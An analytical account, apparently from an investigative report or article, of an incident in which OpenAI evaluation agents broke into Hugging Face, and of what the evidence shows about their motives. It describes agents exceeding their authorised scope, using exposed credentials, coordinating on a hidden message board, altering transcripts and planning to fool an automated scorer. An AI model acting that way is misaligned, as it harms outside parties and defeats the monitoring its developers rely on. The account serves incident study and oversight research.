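OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can break into software. Each agent gets a target program with a known bug and must use the bug to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities. It intended to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet.

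On 8 July, some agents found that they could leave messages for each other in a system that supplied software packages. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents used this message board by 13 July. On 10 July, one of them found Hugging Face login credentials that users had exposed online. Early the next day it found a way to extract data from the company's servers, and hundreds of agents joined in. By the time Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, agents had run their own code in its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

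Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own models on 20 July, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' role the next day.

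### What Hugging Face could tell from actions

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its description of the method. Much of the evidence came from logs on an outside computing environment that the agents had used. Hugging Face matched these with logs from its own platform, so its account doesn't depend on a single record.

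Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, called the resulting timeline "extremely detailed" when it appeared on 28 July. Hugging Face inferred from it that the attack's aim was to cheat on the evaluation. The logs included submissions to the test, which supported this inference. But OpenAI had already disclosed that the attack began during an evaluation, so Hugging Face did not have to work out the motive from the actions alone.

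Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers to ExploitGym in Hugging Face's datasets. The downloads fit this explanation well, since agents took private files belonging to CyberGym, a benchmark that shares many of ExploitGym's tasks. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously. His description is plausible, but an agent with some other use for the same files could have been just as careful.

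The timeline also calls the attacker "the agent", but the transcripts later showed that about 700 agents had taken part. An investigator who asked what "the agent" was trying to do could have been combining the aims of hundreds of agents.

### OpenAI's account of the motive

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August calls the attack "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". The agents had inferred that Hugging Face might host models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

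Both descriptions can be true, depending on what counts as the task. The agents were still trying to get a passing score, but they had given up on getting it with the specified bug. Their assigned objective required using that bug, so the second description is more precise about what went wrong.

"Attempting to solve the evaluations" is also too broad to guide a fix. It covers both an agent that wanted to steal answers and one that wanted to learn how the scoring worked. A company worried about stolen answers would protect the datasets that contain them, but if the agents wanted to understand the scoring, removing impossible tasks or explaining the scoring to agents might do more good.

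OpenAI does add information about training that Hugging Face could not have had. It had trained the research model behind most of the attack to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. During part of that training, agents had access to an earlier, unintended message board. On 12 May, for example, an agent couldn't reach a protein database file it needed, so it left a note asking other agents to upload it. The next day, another agent looking for the same file searched Hugging Face with a login token that someone had exposed online. Neither agent was taking a computer-security test.

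This suggests that the tendency to look for outside help when blocked was not specific to ExploitGym. It doesn't show whether training had rewarded the tendency.

### Why the reasoning mattered

Within hours of the first message on the main board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any of their tasks. In that sense they already had the answers, and an agent that needed only the flag could have submitted it and stopped. An investigator who saw only the downloads, however, would reasonably conclude that the agents were after the answers.

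The agents kept going because they thought the flag alone wouldn't count. They concluded from the published ExploitGym paper that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified bug. ExploitGym's developers estimate that this bug can't be used to break into roughly 30% to 40% of the targets. Agents assigned such targets wanted to know how the scorer decided so that they could fool it. They hoped to find out from records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face.

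Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI did not use a scorer that read transcripts. If so, the agents could have passed by submitting the flag alone, and the attack was pointless even as a way of cheating. As in H3, a false belief explains a choice that would otherwise look like evidence of a different goal. Someone who assumed the agents knew how the scoring worked would have had trouble explaining why they kept looking for information about it.

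Some of the evidence for this belief was on the message board, where one agent described the scorer as "STRICT_CAUSAL", meaning that it checked how an agent had obtained its flag. But the investigators found such messages hard to interpret without the reasoning of the agents that wrote and read them. The agents' behaviour supports the same explanation. They sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the flags for their own tasks, which would make little sense unless they thought the scorer would find the flag in the transcript and disqualify the newcomer.

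Some evidence also suggests the reasoning was candid. Agents often discussed hiding their actions from the scorer but showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, and a search of the transcripts found no attempts to do so. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest the agents may have learned in training not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning, since OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their reasoning. An agent that didn't expect its reasoning to be read had less reason to write a false explanation, although it could still have been wrong about what drove its choices.

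### One agent's aim over three days

The investigators could also follow individual agents through the transcripts and messages. One called itself PHASEONE plus a suffix that OpenAI has redacted. It joined the board on the morning of 9 July with the same task as the board's founder, an agent that had already concluded that the specified bug could not reveal the flag.

In a few of its early assignments to other agents, PHASEONE still asked them to look for a permitted solution, so it was pursuing its assigned objective at first, at least in part. The founder, which had a smaller budget left, passed on its notes and the claim about the strict scorer.

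PHASEONE had seen the flag, so it expected to fail even if it later found a permitted solution. It began looking for a way to make a forbidden solution look legitimate and to hide that it had seen the flag. In a passage that OpenAI partly redacted, it wrote, "We should build [a way to delegate], not own everything." It then sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active.

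PHASEONE did not start the attack on Hugging Face. The founder had noticed a restricted dataset there, containing another model's attempts at similar tasks, and had asked whether anyone had credentials. After the attack began on 11 July, PHASEONE sent out related assignments. It hoped to learn how the scorer worked, and that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the target programs, which could have given the agents another way to pass. It acknowledged in a message that this was unlikely. The agents it assigned found no connection, and PHASEONE then seemed to lose interest.

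That change is useful evidence because it resembles the counterfactual test for intention. If PHASEONE took part to find the connection, it had a reason to stop once the search failed, whereas an agent that wanted Hugging Face's data for its own sake would have carried on. But PHASEONE's transcript ends soon afterwards, so the agent may just have run out of budget.

PHASEONE probably kept the broader aim of getting a passing score throughout, but changed its view of which steps were necessary. Some other agents are harder to explain this way, because they agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but give the other agents useful information. One of them still had a very large budget when others urged it to end its run. It wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It had seen its flag and expected to be disqualified, so it thought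 it was giving up very little. Its choice is therefore weaker evidence that it wanted to help others than the word "sacrifice" suggests.

### The motives of 100 agents

The table gives Wijk and colleagues' full set of overlapping labels for the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, around 8 to 9 am UTC on 11 July.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it or its source code | 97 |
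| Task solutions, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

At least 86 agents must have had both of the top two labels, so the table can't show whether the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer or to steal answers.

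The investigators also had an AI system label each agent's primary motive. It labeled about 60% as trying to understand or access the scorer and about 30% as looking for solutions or other agents' records. If 15 of the roughly 60 agents in the first group belonged in the second, the two motives would be equally common. An error of that size is possible because an agent might seek the record of another agent's run either to find a solution or to learn how the scorer had judged that run. Wijk and colleagues consider the two motives often hard to tell apart, and they had not checked the labels closely.

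The investigators conclude that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by understanding the scorer. This conclusion has support beyond the labels, because the agents already had the flags and many were confident that their tasks had no permitted solution to steal. But it describes the group more accurately than it describes some individual agents. Agents often had no clear idea of how the attack would help, and joined in the hope of finding something useful. The agent that became one of the attack's main coordinators wrote about finding hidden logs of earlier attempts at its exact task, even if those attempts had failed. The passage the investigators quote from it doesn't mention the scorer.

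The agents' reasons for concealment also matter, because California's deception clause applies when a model deceives its developer "to subvert the controls or monitoring". In every case Wijk and colleagues saw where agents wrote about changing their transcripts, the purpose was to fool the automatic scorer. Agents often wrote about getting past automated security checks at Hugging Face and OpenAI, but rarely about avoiding detection by people. A regulator applying the clause would have to decide whether a test's scorer counts as monitoring and whether fooling a developer's software counts as deceiving the developer. The reasoning text could show what the agents were trying to get past, but not settle either legal question.

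### Limits of the evidence

Wijk and colleagues planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. The first sets of transcripts, about 285 altogether, came from OpenAI's searches for signs of the intrusion. A later check by OpenAI indicated that they covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected with a simple search for agents that had used the board. Some were already in the earlier sets, so the final total was about 1,300.

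The additional data changed the investigators' understanding as well as their numbers. Until the third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" referred to a phase of a project. With the fuller set of transcripts, they traced messages to their authors and discovered that PHASEONE was an agent's name.

They tested the final set by choosing 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had produced each one. They found it for 93. Because some transcripts had gaps or ended early, they estimate that they had just over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The other main source was a copy of the board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI estimates that the copy contained at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised communication through the package system, although agents also used some outside services.

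The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but not the time of each action. The investigators estimated the missing times from moments when an agent had seen a clock or a dated reply. When they hid about 139,000 known times and estimated each one from those around it, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours. Their estimates also matched 20 exact times obtained from OpenAI to within a few minutes. The estimates are accurate enough to follow an agent's aims from one stage to the next, but in parts of a transcript with few known times, they may not show which of two agents had an idea first.

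About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had altered, although the changes the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

The limits on analysis are more serious for the finding about motive. Most transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, using about $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice. In one case it reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.

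GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They did not catch it lying, but it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. For example, when an agent submitted a malicious change to a Hugging Face repository with a harmless-sounding description, the model's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wanting to understand a scorer sounds more innocent than wanting to steal answers, so the model might have put too many agents in the 60% group.

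The investigators could not test the motives of most of the agents by re-running them, because OpenAI had deactivated the research model and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. GPT-5.6 Sol was still available, but only about 5% of the agents used it. With access to the research model, an investigator could have restored some agents to the point just before they joined and told them that nothing would read their transcripts. If the agents then submitted their flags and stopped, that would show that the false belief was an important cause of the attack. If they went on to search Hugging Face for solutions, that would count against the explanation based on the scorer.

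### How much each conclusion can claim

The table places the main conclusions on the ordering of claims proposed for audit findings.

| Conclusion | Type of claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The agents had to use one specified bug | What OpenAI told them to do | Strong, from the instructions |
| Agents broke into Hugging Face | What the agents did | Strong, from both companies' records |
| They went beyond their task | Departure from an instruction | Strong, because the instructions ruled out other approaches |
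| They wanted information about the scorer | What the agents wrote | Good for the group, weaker for any one agent |
| This aim, more than stealing answers, drove the attack | An explanation that survived experiments | Plausible, but no experiment tested it |
| The research model tends to act this way when blocked | A trained disposition | Suggestive, mostly from OpenAI's own account |

The companies' records can support the claim that agents broke in even if they differ on some details. For example, OpenAI counts 14 credentials in the 10 July discovery, while Wijk and colleagues mention two working ones. The counts may cover different things.

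The instructions can't show whether the agents knew they were exceeding their task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The investigators found strong evidence that agents often recognised they were exceeding their task, but they looked for it in a sample of only 10 to 30 transcripts. That is enough to conclude that many agents knew, but not to estimate how many.

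The three reconstructions also overlap too much to count as independent confirmation of the motive. OpenAI supplied the transcripts to Wijk and colleagues and used their assessment in its own analysis. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside their remit. Hugging Face had its own evidence only of the actions.

### Who set the terms

OpenAI decided which period the investigators could examine. The agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts they reviewed were from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) drew attention to the restriction but gave the period as 7 to 13 July. Both periods exclude the message board used in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure.

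The agreement also limited the investigation to seven questions, including what the agents' reasoning was and whether they had concealed their actions. It excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The company under investigation had therefore ruled out the questions that might have revealed most about how it trained its model.

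OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. It removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model, and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators had used more than 100 in their private report, so they paraphrased some of the others. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

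Wijk and colleagues defend these terms in their report. They did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They acknowledge that this concern and METR's need for good working relationships affected their judgement during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. They also say that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions, apart from the redactions they noted.

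Their defence is fairly convincing for the finding about motive. The agents' reasoning was within the agreed scope, and OpenAI twice invited the investigators back when they pointed out gaps in the data, eventually giving them nearly all the relevant transcripts. The defence is much less convincing for the questions about training, because cooperation within the agreed scope can't replace evidence from outside it. Readers also have to trust the investigators' paraphrases and choice of quotations, since OpenAI has not published the transcripts needed to reclassify the 100 agents independently.
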